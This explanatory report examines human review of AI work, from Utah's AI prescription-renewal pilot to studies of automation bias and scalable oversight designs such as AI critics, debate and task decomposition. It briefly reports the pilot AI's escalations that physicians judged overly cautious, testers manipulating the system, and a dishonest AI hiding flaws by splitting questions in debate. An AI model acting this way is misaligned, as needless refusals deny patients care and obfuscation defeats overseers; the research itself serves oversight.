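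Human review in Doctronic's Utah prescription renewal pilot is supposed to shrink in three phases. In the first, a licensed practitioner must authorise every renewal. In the second, the company checks 10% of cases, and in the third it checks a random sample, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in the first phase, with a doctor approving every renewal.

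Over the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When that physician wanted more information about a case, a second physician reviewed it. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two thought renewal was appropriate. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of requests, and physicians called 31% of those escalations overly cautious.

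The 91% is more informative than the 97%. The second physician saw only cases that the first had declined to approve, so his opinion could only raise the figure. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that, before the pilot, Doctronic had cited a 99% match between its AI's treatment plans and clinicians' plans. That figure was for a different task, and the pilot's first reviewers agreed with the AI less often.

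Another reason for caution is that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent review. They also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a recent fall, a physician would not know to refuse the patient's blood pressure drug. The patient's full medical record might show the fall. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines whether the state should require access to such records, weighing their advantages against the information clinicians ordinarily have when they renew a prescription.

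About three months in, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic gave the state its own analyses of cases where the AI and the supervising clinicians disagreed, and none of these cases rated worse than "minor-to-moderate risk" on a published risk scale. Outside testers found possible weaknesses when they tried to manipulate the system, but the state thought the safeguards largely contained them for typical users.

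Doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class before the AI handles that class alone, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. If they found no serious mistakes in those 250, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 80, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. That would be too high for a service handling many thousands of renewals. Later sampling can improve the estimate if the company picks cases at random, but a sample of 100 would have about a 90% chance of missing a mistake that occurs once in a thousand renewals.

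In April, Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot, saying it had learned of the programme only after the launch. The state replied that physicians were reviewing every recommendation, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. This reply addressed the board's concern about the first phase but not about the next two phases. The state and the board have since formed a working group.

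Liability should shift as clinicians review fewer renewals. In the first phase, the practitioner who authorises a renewal is liable for it like any other prescriber. Later, most renewals will be issued without a clinician's approval. Utah has agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic while the company keeps to its contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). That protects the company from state discipline, but it should not stop an injured patient from suing. Doctronic has said it bought malpractice insurance covering the AI. It is unclear how a court would divide the blame among the company, the pharmacist and the doctor who wrote the original prescription.

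Federal law is a separate problem because Utah cannot waive it. Under FDA guidance, software that advises patients is a device, but the agency has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

### Whether AI could hold a medical licence

Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press in reference to the Utah pilot that "we have crossed a threshold". In his view, the state had in effect given a medical licence to a non-human. In November 2026 the AMA set out a policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician.

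The AMA distinguishes tools that support health care from the practice of medicine. It says its June 2026 policies had already described AI as "an assistive tool—not an autonomous decision-maker" and called for transparency, accountability and physician oversight. Its chief executive, John Whyte, has warned that using AI without physician input poses serious risks to patients and clinicians. Becker's Hospital Review, in its report on the Utah pilot, mentions concerns that patients with addictions might manipulate an automated system and that AI might miss a subtle sign or a drug interaction that a doctor would catch.

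Licensing also assumes a person whom a board can question and who, unlike software, has a livelihood to lose. An update can change how software behaves after it has passed its tests. One flaw can affect every patient who uses it, while a doctor's bad habit harms only her own patients. However, a company can correct software everywhere at once.

Supporters of AI prescribing argue that legislators wrote the licensing laws long before this technology existed and should update them. They also point to patients who go without care. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, attributes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States to people not taking their medicines, and says that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting prescriptions. These are the company's figures, and the 30% includes people who can't afford the drug, whom a faster renewal would not help. The AMA also has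 an interest in the outcome, because it represents doctors, whose work AI might replace.

A licence would also give the state some control, because a board can restrict or revoke it. Utah is relying instead on a contract it negotiated with a single company. But eye screening suggests that regulators can do without a licence for AI. The FDA approved one product for one task after a trial, and the maker took on the liability. A medical licence covers the whole of medicine, and neither the eye trial nor the Utah results come close to supporting one that broad for AI.

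The AMA seems willing to consider AI's authority case by case. Its October framework for AI agents requires AI to earn clinical authority through evidence (Bruce, 2026, *AMA*). *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reports that two months earlier, in another framework, the association insisted that doctors remain central to patient care. The two positions are compatible if AI can earn authority over a narrow task while a doctor remains responsible for the patient.

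State legislatures decide who may practise medicine, so the AMA cannot enforce its policy. Pavelle says that Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona, and that Texas and Wyoming have programmes like the one Utah used to waive its rules.

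## How often human reviewers catch errors in AI work

Utah plans to let doctors check only a sample of AI prescription renewals, which will protect patients only if the doctors notice bad renewals in the sample. The rules for lawyers, auditors and engineers also depend on the signer noticing errors. Researchers have run many experiments, mostly in medicine, on how well people catch an AI's errors. They know less about whether having to sign makes people look harder, and nearly all of that evidence comes from work done without AI.

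### What reviewers catch

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed 2,784 people in the United States ten tables each from company reports. Each table came with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and people had to decide whether the figure was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures and planted the errors themselves. People caught 82% of the figures with mistaken digits, about 77% of those taken from the wrong cell of the table, and only 31% of those that broke a definition printed at the bottom of the screen. These percentages are recall rates, calculated over all the times people saw an error of that kind.

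Lawyers should do better on legal concepts than online workers did on emissions rules, but they will probably still miss more misdescribed holdings than wrong docket numbers.

Reviewers with expertise and training still miss AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions if they wished. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors in three of the six suggestions. Across all six cases, those doctors' first choice of diagnosis was right 76% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the other group. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the doctors who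 got bad advice did nearly 30 points worse on the other three.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. The key question was whether the share was above or below 25%, the level needed for a common DNA test. In 7% of the AI-assisted estimates, an expert who had been on the correct side of that threshold when working alone moved to the wrong side, in agreement with the AI. That 7% is a share of all AI-assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the rate was higher when the AI was wrong.

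An older study of knee scans reports enough detail to work out the more useful figure. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, had 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals look for a torn ligament in 200 MRI cases. Each clinician read every case twice, once with AI and once without, two weeks apart and in random order. With AI, their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. In 132 of the AI-assisted diagnoses, however, a clinician who had been right alone went along with a wrong AI. Those 132 look rare or common depending on the comparison:

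| The 132 misled diagnoses as a share of | |
|---|---|
| all 8,000 AI-assisted diagnoses | 1.7% |
| the 290 AI-assisted diagnoses that were wrong | 45.5% |
| the roughly 560 diagnoses where the AI was wrong and the clinician had been right alone | about 24% |

The AI was wrong in about 9% of the readings. In those readings, the clinicians reached the right diagnosis 67% of the time with the AI and 77% of the time without it. They were still much more accurate overall with the AI because it was usually right. All 20 clinicians interviewed afterward denied that the AI had misled them.

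In the best-known experiment on this subject, published by Dratsch and colleagues in 2023 and described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale after seeing a suggested rating. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The suggestions did not come from a real AI, and few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong 30% of the time. In the MASAI trial, radiologists working with real software found more cancers than those without it.

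Laboratory studies may also overstate how well reviewers catch errors, because they plant so many. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If the same holds for documents, reviewers will catch a smaller share of an AI's errors as the AI improves. There would still be fewer errors overall, but a trial with errors in half the cases would overstate the share that reviewers catch in everyday use.

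Reviewers may also be influenced by who they think did the work. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), Greek teachers saw a piece of student work with a wrong grade and were told that either an AI or a fellow teacher had given the grade. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, more than 1,300 teachers took part. They corrected overly generous grades about equally often in both cases, but were less likely to correct an overly harsh grade if they thought it came from an AI. Teachers who described themselves as confident with technology were among the least likely to challenge it.

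Catch rates for lawyers, auditors and programmers are much harder to find. The closest legal evidence comes from a randomised trial by Schwarcz and colleagues in which law students completed six tasks. AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) reports that students using Vincent AI, a tool that draws on legal sources, submitted work with about as many hallucinations as students using no AI. Work by students using o1-preview, a general reasoning model from OpenAI, had more. The trial measured only the hallucinations left in the finished work, so it doesn't show how many errors each tool made or how many the students caught.

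In experiments, auditors were less likely to follow up warning signs from data tests they had not helped develop, according to AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests*. But Gies Business (2026) describes research in which auditors who felt that AI threatened their skills discounted good AI-supported advice. A firm that simply tells its staff to distrust AI could make them more likely to discount good advice. Programmers may have the greatest need for figures on how often reviewers catch errors, since *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes their work as shifting from writing code to evaluating what an AI wrote.

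### How often the tools are wrong

The number of errors that get past a reviewer also depends on how many the draft contained. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight generations of ChatGPT the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 of the resulting case citations. GPT-3.5 invented or mismatched about 25% of its citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for a 2024 version of GPT-4o but was 6.57% for the later GPT-5.1. At GPT-5.1's rate, a brief with forty citations would contain two or three false ones on average. These rates are percentages of all the citations each model produced, and they exclude real cases that the model misdescribed.

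Liu and colleagues also tested AI checkers on excerpts from legal briefs with planted errors. GPT-5, with access to legal databases and the web, found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, found only 62.8% of the errors, but about 76% of the passages it flagged were wrong. The share of errors found again varied with the kind of error. GPT-5 found 95% of the altered quotations, 83% of the misstated holdings and 53% of the wrong page numbers. The correct page numbers are often available only in paid databases.

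Better models than these are already available, and Liu and colleagues did not report how lawyers would do on the same excerpts. That comparison would be useful because the original briefs dated from before 2022, and the checker found more than ten citation typos in them that their human authors had missed.

Specialised legal products make mistakes too. A 2024 study found hallucinations in the leading ones, though LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) cautions that the study seems to have tested older versions. LLRX also notes that in April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared, apparently after August 2025, with Westlaw's CoCounsel.

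Some newer models guess much more often than others when they can't answer a question correctly. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of difficult factual questions. It reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. A month earlier, it reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

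The firm's "hallucination rate" of 59% for Astra leaves out every question the model answered correctly, so it does not mean that 59% of what Astra writes is false, though a lawyer could easily read it that way. A model with a much higher hallucination rate can still make fewer mistakes. Suppose one model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrong on 59% of the rest, which produces about three wrong answers. A second model that answers 50 correctly and guesses wrong on only 11% of the rest produces five or six.

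The rate also doesn't apply to a brief or an audit. A legal tool can look up a case before citing it, and an audit tool mostly compares records it has been given. Many of their errors, such as misreading a holding or matching the wrong invoice, have little to do with whether a model guesses when it lacks a fact. A model that doesn't guess also leaves a gap in the draft that the signer has to notice.

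### Whether signing makes people check

The effect of accountability that Mosier and colleagues found in 1996 seems to depend on what people are accountable for. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found it in people who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A signer whose employer counts documents per hour is mainly accountable for speed instead.

The Star's *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026) reports an experiment in which Emma Wiles and her colleagues gave 1,261 managers five documents containing errors and 20 minutes to review as many as they could. They told the managers that the author was an AI tool, an AI employee or a human. Overall, this made little difference. But among the 23% of managers whose companies listed AI agents on their organisational charts, those who thought an "AI employee" had written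 the documents caught 16% fewer errors than those who thought an "AI tool" had. They also felt less accountable and more often asked for someone else to review the work.

Wiles's explanation supports the case for signatures. She said in HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* that people read an AI-drafted email before sending it because "it has my name at the bottom". Her experiment did not test this directly, since nobody had to sign anything. Companies that put AI on their organization charts may differ from other companies in ways that affect how their managers read.

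The best evidence on actual signatures comes from auditing. Britain began requiring audit partners to sign in their own names for financial years starting in April 2008. Carcello and Li (2013) found that companies' accounts then showed fewer signs of managers adjusting profits, and that auditors qualified their opinions more often. Audit fees also rose, which could mean partners did more work or charged for the extra risk. But the change coincided with the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be careful.

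Cunningham and colleagues (2019) compared audits from before and after the United States started naming audit partners in 2017, using companies that the change affected less as a benchmark. They found little evidence that audit quality had improved.

Publishing an American audit partner's name may have added little, because inspectors had already been reviewing audits for more than a decade and the partner's firm and client always knew who she was. The two studies therefore don't establish that only signing works. Both also inferred audit quality from indirect signs, because nobody knows how many errors the auditors missed.

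One widely cited claim about signatures has been discredited. Shu and colleagues (2012) reported that people were more honest if they signed a form at the top, before filling it in, than at the bottom. In their most striking result, insurance customers who signed first reported driving about 10% more miles. In 2020, the same researchers and two others published six new studies, including a close repeat with 1,235 people, and found no effect. The next year, the bloggers at Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the mileage data, and the journal retracted the original paper. We can learn little from this about whether signatures matter, because everyone in the experiments signed somewhere, but moving the signature line is not an easy way to get more careful reviews.

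Even a signer who takes her liability seriously may check too little. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who weighs the effort of checking against the cost to her of a mistake. Leaving aside the work of fixing what she finds, an extra hour of checking is worth:

chance that the draft is wrong × added chance of catching it × what the error would cost her

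Suppose a lawyer faces a $10,000 penalty for missing a serious error, one draft in 20 contains one, and another hour of checking raises her chance of finding it by 20 percentage points. That hour is worth $100 to her. If the AI improves until only one draft in 200 has a serious error, the hour is worth $10, and she will reasonably stop sooner. The hour would still be worth $1,000 to her client, who could lose $1 million from the error.

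The model, which does not depend on automation bias or laziness, also predicts that a small improvement in the AI can make a worker stop checking its output entirely. Huang and colleagues conclude that better AI can leave an institution with worse results from some workers. A larger penalty would encourage checking, but their result is theoretical, and nobody has measured how lawyers or doctors respond.

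Beck and colleagues offered some workers a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth. The bonus had no meaningful effect, but it was tiny compared with a court sanction. Requiring workers to supply the correct figure for each error they flagged mattered more. Those workers missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. Signers, too, usually have to fix the errors they find, often just before a deadline.

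### Signing by the thousand

A signature doesn't always mean that the signer reviewed the document. After the housing crash, mortgage companies in many US states needed sworn statements from employees to foreclose on homes. Jeffrey Stephan, who worked for GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed as many as 10,000 foreclosure documents a month. At that rate, he had about a minute for each if he worked 168 hours a month and did nothing else. He swore in the statements that he personally knew the facts, but admitted that he often did not.

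GMAC Mortgage called this a procedural failure and said that it had never meant to bypass the courts and that the facts in the statements were accurate. Federal bank regulators later examined about 2,800 foreclosure files from the largest mortgage companies. Their 2011 report partly supports the company's account, since it found that the borrowers were seriously behind on their payments. But it also found some foreclosures that should not have gone ahead, for instance because the borrower had filed for bankruptcy or was keeping to a trial repayment plan. A signer could not have caught these errors by reading the statement, however carefully, because it left those facts out.

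At the health insurer Cigna, software compared each treatment with a list of diagnoses for which the company would pay, and sent mismatches to a doctor to deny. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of work. Three minutes per claim would have taken 15,000 hours, the full-time work of roughly 45 doctors over those two months. According to ProPublica, one doctor denied about 60,000 claims in a month, which would have left her ten seconds per claim if she had no other duties.

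Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system did not use AI and sped up payment for common, inexpensive tests. It also said the review did not deny anyone care because it took place after treatment. The point about timing is a fair answer to the charge that Cigna withheld treatment, though patients could still get the bill. It does not explain what the doctors' signatures added. If matching codes needs no medical judgment, Cigna could have argued for letting software do it openly.

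In both cases, the employer organised the work so that a proper check was impossible, and the signers went along with it for years despite being personally responsible. Dividing working time by the number of signatures is a crude test, and it can't show whether a slower reviewer checks well. But it needs only a log, and it would have exposed both practices.

### What makes a review work

Reviewers need enough time to make the check that would reveal the error, but more time doesn't reliably produce better reviews. It helps little if the reviewer doesn't understand a definition the check depends on. When Rosbach and colleagues limited the pathologists' time, wrong AI estimates misled them no more often, but the resulting mistakes were larger. In the emissions experiment, time spent on the task was barely correlated with accuracy, although an analysis that accounted for other factors found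 a positive link.

Reviewers also need to find out which errors they missed. The knee clinicians who insisted that the AI had not misled them had no way of knowing otherwise. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students. Those who had met fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had never met one. These are self-ratings, however, and careful students may simply find more fabrications. General warnings seem to help somewhat. In the experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of people told that the AI made mistakes said afterward that they had noticed some, compared with about 82% of the rest.

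Planting known errors gives reviewers feedback and measures their recall. Airport security already does this with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then tells the screener whether she spotted them. A law firm could put false citations into drafts, count how many its reviewers catch, and keep a list so that it can remove them all before filing. It would need a fair number of them to measure recall precisely. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20, her measured recall is 80%, but her true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. If she catches 80 of 100, the range narrows to between 71% and 87%. The planted errors should also resemble the ones that matter. A test of typing mistakes would have given Beck's workers a score of about 82% and would not have revealed the 31%.

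Two reviewers who check the same documents separately can provide a rough estimate of recall, the share of errors a reviewer catches, without planted errors. Suppose one finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, with 8 in common. The first reviewer caught 8 of the second's 10, which suggests a recall of about 80% and a total of around 15 errors. This works only if the two reviewers miss different things. If the same subtle errors get past both, the estimated recall will be too high. This can also happen when the second reviewer is an AI similar to the one that wrote the draft. Where mistakes eventually become known, an organisation can instead wait and count them, as the MASAI trial did with cancers that appeared after a clear screening.

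Showing reviewers the AI's reasoning is a popular way to help them catch errors, and the FDA's exemption for medical software relies on it, but the evidence is discouraging. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a 2023 study in which a deliberately biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 percentage points. Accuracy still fell by about nine points when the AI also explained its predictions.

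Another approach is to withhold the AI's answer when it is likely to mislead. Wang and colleagues identified a range of uncertain AI outputs that were likely to mislead, and estimated that hiding them would have reduced automation bias by 41.7%. They tested this on the same data they had used to find the range, so the real benefit would probably be smaller. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, later found that withholding weak predictions can improve how well people and AI perform together.

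A reviewer can also form her own view before she sees the AI's. Fogliato and colleagues tested this in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterward, whether it was right or wrong. The practice therefore helps reviewers resist bad advice but also leads them to reject some good advice, so it is most useful where the reviewer is strong and the AI is unproven. A 2026 University of Minnesota trial, described by Midwest Frontier AI, compared about 100 law students who used AI from the outset with others who used it only as a final editor. Minnesota Law Magazine's *Research Insights* (2026) concludes that AI helps most when lawyers can assess its output independently, and can do harm when it replaces careful reasoning.

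A radiologist who forms her own view of every scan before opening the AI's draft saves only the time it takes to write the report. A hospital could instead require this step for a random tenth of scans. Comparing her initial view with her signed report would show how often the draft changes her mind, and a later review of the scans where she and the draft first disagreed would show how often the draft was right.

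## Where a required signer fits in scalable oversight designs

A radiologist who reads every scan before opening the AI's draft keeps her judgment independent but saves little time. Scalable oversight researchers look for ways to reduce the human reviewer's work. Most of them want accurate feedback for training AI systems, and nobody in their experiments certifies the results. But each of the five designs below leaves a person some question to decide, and that question limits what she could truthfully certify.

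### AI critique of AI work

One AI drafts the work. A second AI reads the request and the draft, then lists suspected faults, each attached to a passage. The person sees the draft with these comments, checks them, and decides which to accept and whether the draft is good enough.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022), people who saw a model's critiques found more faults than people who didn't, in about the same time. Most of the additional faults were minor, but some were serious.

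In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a critic model to review code. They paid contractors to hide bugs in programs written by ChatGPT and asked other contractors to review them. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each review, yet the critic caught substantially more of the bugs. Contractors working with the critic were about as thorough as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary bugs than it did.

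The OpenAI team also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, people who reread the answer judged it much worse than its rating 24% of the time. When a second reviewer reread "flawless" answers without a critique, the figure was 6%. The comparison is slightly unfair because the critic chose which answers people reread, but it suggests that a second human reader without a critique catches fewer problems than a signer might hope.

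*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test with 100 errors planted in ten research papers. Several AI systems together caught far more of the errors than one system alone. General-purpose models cost about four cents per error found, so a signer could afford to run several. Refine.ink, a specialised paper-checking service, cost $8.77 per error found but caught some that the general-purpose models missed. Each extra system may raise false alarms, which the signer would have to sort through.

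An AI critic can also fail to show the signer which problems matter most. At the AAAI-26 conference on AI, an AI system reviewed the submitted papers in under 24 hours. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that survey respondents preferred its reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. But the system misread some tables and equations and was poor at ranking problems by importance.

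AI critique is already in heavy everyday use for software. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a reviewer that checks every proposed code change inside OpenAI and more than 100,000 a day from outside. Programmers change their code after 52.7% of its comments. The team wanted it to comment only when this sum is high enough:

chance the comment is right × cost it would save − cost of checking it − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm

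Trębacz and colleagues feared that programmers would stop using a review tool that raised too many false alarms, so they deliberately accepted lower recall. This makes a clean review weaker evidence that the code is sound, because the tool may not report a fault that it rates as only fairly likely. They warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee. A lawyer who could face a penalty for citing one invented case would probably prefer more false alarms and fewer misses.

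After using a critic, a signer can truthfully certify that she read the draft, ran a named checker and resolved each comment. She can also say she believes the work is right, and that belief is better supported if someone has measured the checker's recall on similar work. If she read only the flagged passages, she can't certify that she reviewed the document.

### Debate before a human judge

In a debate, one AI defends a piece of work, another attacks it, and a person decides who is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this design in 2018. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One AI submits a large change to a program, and the other objects that a certain function returns the wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step. The second disputes a single step, which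 uses a shared library of code. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version. The judge now only has to look up which version the company runs, which she can do without understanding the program.

Irving and his co-authors supported the idea with a mathematical argument. A judge who can solve only problems that a computer could solve quickly could reach correct answers to a much larger class of problems by judging a debate between two ideal opponents. This class, called PSPACE, contains problems that a computer can solve with limited memory, though perhaps only after an enormous amount of time. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) calls it "tempting" to conclude that people could supervise AI on all such problems, but argues that the theory should centre on learning. Another theoretical paper, *Debate is efficient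 with your time* (2026), finds that the judge needs to inspect very little of the transcript, which would matter to a signer who receives 120 drafts a day.

The original argument assumes that the attacker can find the flaw. A dishonest AI can prevent this by splitting an easy question into many hard ones, so that its opponent knows there is a mistake somewhere but cannot locate it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore changed the attacker's job:

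1. The first AI, the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims.
2. The second AI, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one probability and argues that it is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues on that smaller claim until it reaches something a person can judge.

An estimator that can't find the flaw can still win by giving low probabilities to claims that nobody can establish. But the method also rejects correct arguments whose conclusions would change if the probabilities moved slightly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had to correct their definition of this condition after finding an error in the main theorem. Under their method, a legal argument that depends on ten doubtful steps could lose even if it were correct.

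Recent trials with human judges give debate modest support. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. In the main debate experiment, each judge chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, but it did not improve among judges who questioned a single AI defending one side.

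The first figure is below 50% partly because the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the subject. Still, guessing would get half the answers right, and nobody should sign based on a method that leaves the judge wrong 42% of the time. Judges who were at least 85% confident got 75% of their answers right, but they made up little more than a quarter of the total. A lawyer judging a point of law would probably do better than these laypeople.

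Carro and colleagues got their best human result, 65.3%, by combining the votes of several judges and giving more weight to confident ones. Letting the judges discuss the debate first added nothing. Most certification rules ask for one signer, who would miss this benefit unless she could consult independent colleagues.

Other trials are less encouraging. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who saw opposing arguments did no better overall than people who only consulted the model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation, though all its judges were AI models. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairings of a strong AI with a weaker judge. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Further rebuttals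 made no measurable difference. If people behave the same way, a single critique would serve a signer almost as well as a full debate.

Oversight also gets harder as the overseen system's lead in ability grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had AI models oversee one another in four games, including debate. They rated the models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games in eleven. For a 400-point gap in general ability, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate and 9% to 14% in the other games, even with a chain of models each overseeing a slightly stronger one. Estimated success was lower still against stronger systems. The exact figures do not apply to people, but the trend is a bad sign for a human signer, who won't improve as fast as the models do.

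After a debate, a signer can certify that she considered both sides and decided a stated question, but not that she reviewed the whole work, because the debate was meant to spare her that review.

### Breaking the work into checkable parts

A brief with forty citations already comes in separate parts. When work isn't already divided, an AI can split it into parts, answer them and mark the ones it is unsure about. A person answers the marked parts and may correct the others, and the AI then combines the answers into a final result.

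In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had an AI split each question into about nine parts and send a fifth of the parts to people. They used questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on factual searches. It did not change on questions about whether an AI was being deceptive, and fell by almost 42 points on graduate-level science questions. The test had only 122 questions across eight datasets, so each figure rests on few answers.

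The failure on deception matters to a signer because she could have noticed the problem only by comparing the list of parts with the original task. The AI had divided the conversations by subject matter, such as gardening advice, so none of the parts covered whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. Someone who answered every part correctly would still have missed the point of the question.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports another problem, from a larger study with 416 raters. Splitting the work into parts raised the accuracy of three-person panels from 62.5% to 64.5%, but on questions that the AI model Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The panels did better overall because they agreed more often with Gemini's correct answers. In one dataset, the AI had already filled in 96% of the parts, so people were mostly reviewing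 its answers. The researchers caution that these comparisons do not establish cause, but the results are worrying because a signer is there to catch the AI's errors.

People can also check the steps an AI agent took. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues redesigned the display of those steps after two rounds of testing in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026). In their final study, with twelve people, the new display helped users find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and users were more confident when they missed an error. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. The researchers concluded that the usual step-by-step summaries create an "illusion of accountability".

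Even when a task is divided well, some judgments remain difficult. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that experts will disagree about some parts, and that the parts are hard to recombine when they share uncertainties. For example, an audit team's tests of sales, customer debts and stock may all agree because they rely on the same forged shipping records.

A signer can certify the parts she decided herself. She may also be able to certify that she directed the work, if she chose how to divide it and settled the important parts before the AI built on them. An engineer who sets the stopping points for a footbridge design would be in this position. The other oversight designs offer little support for a signer's claim that she directed the work.

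### AI graders supervised through human samples

In this design, an AI grader judges every item and people judge some of them. They can judge the items where the grader is least confident, which should improve the results, or a random sample, which shows how good the results are.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested the first approach at Google DeepMind. An AI grader and human raters judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were accurate. The grader was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. When people took over the 280 sentences where the grader was least confident, accuracy rose to 89.3%. It reached 91.3% when those people could also see the evidence the AI had found, but not its verdict. Showing them the verdict and the AI's confidence made them rely on the AI too much.

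Nobody double-checked the other 1,638 sentences. The published percentages imply that the grader was right on about 92% of them, so someone who signed for the whole set would be signing for roughly 125 mistakes.

Later attempts gained less. Xu and colleagues improved on the AI alone by only 0.4 points. Shi and colleagues calculated that always choosing correctly between the human answer and the answer from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet would give 78.0% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. But the rules they tested for choosing between people and AI did slightly worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The AI's stated confidence was a poor predictor of where it needed help.

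A signer therefore also needs a random sample, like those auditors draw and Utah plans to use for prescription renewals. If she finds no errors in 300 randomly chosen items, the error rate in the rest is probably below 1%, provided she would have noticed any errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. At those rates, in a sample of 100 ratings with ten errors, they would flag about four of the errors and nine correct ratings. The total of thirteen would be close to the true count of ten, even though about nine of the objections would be mistaken.

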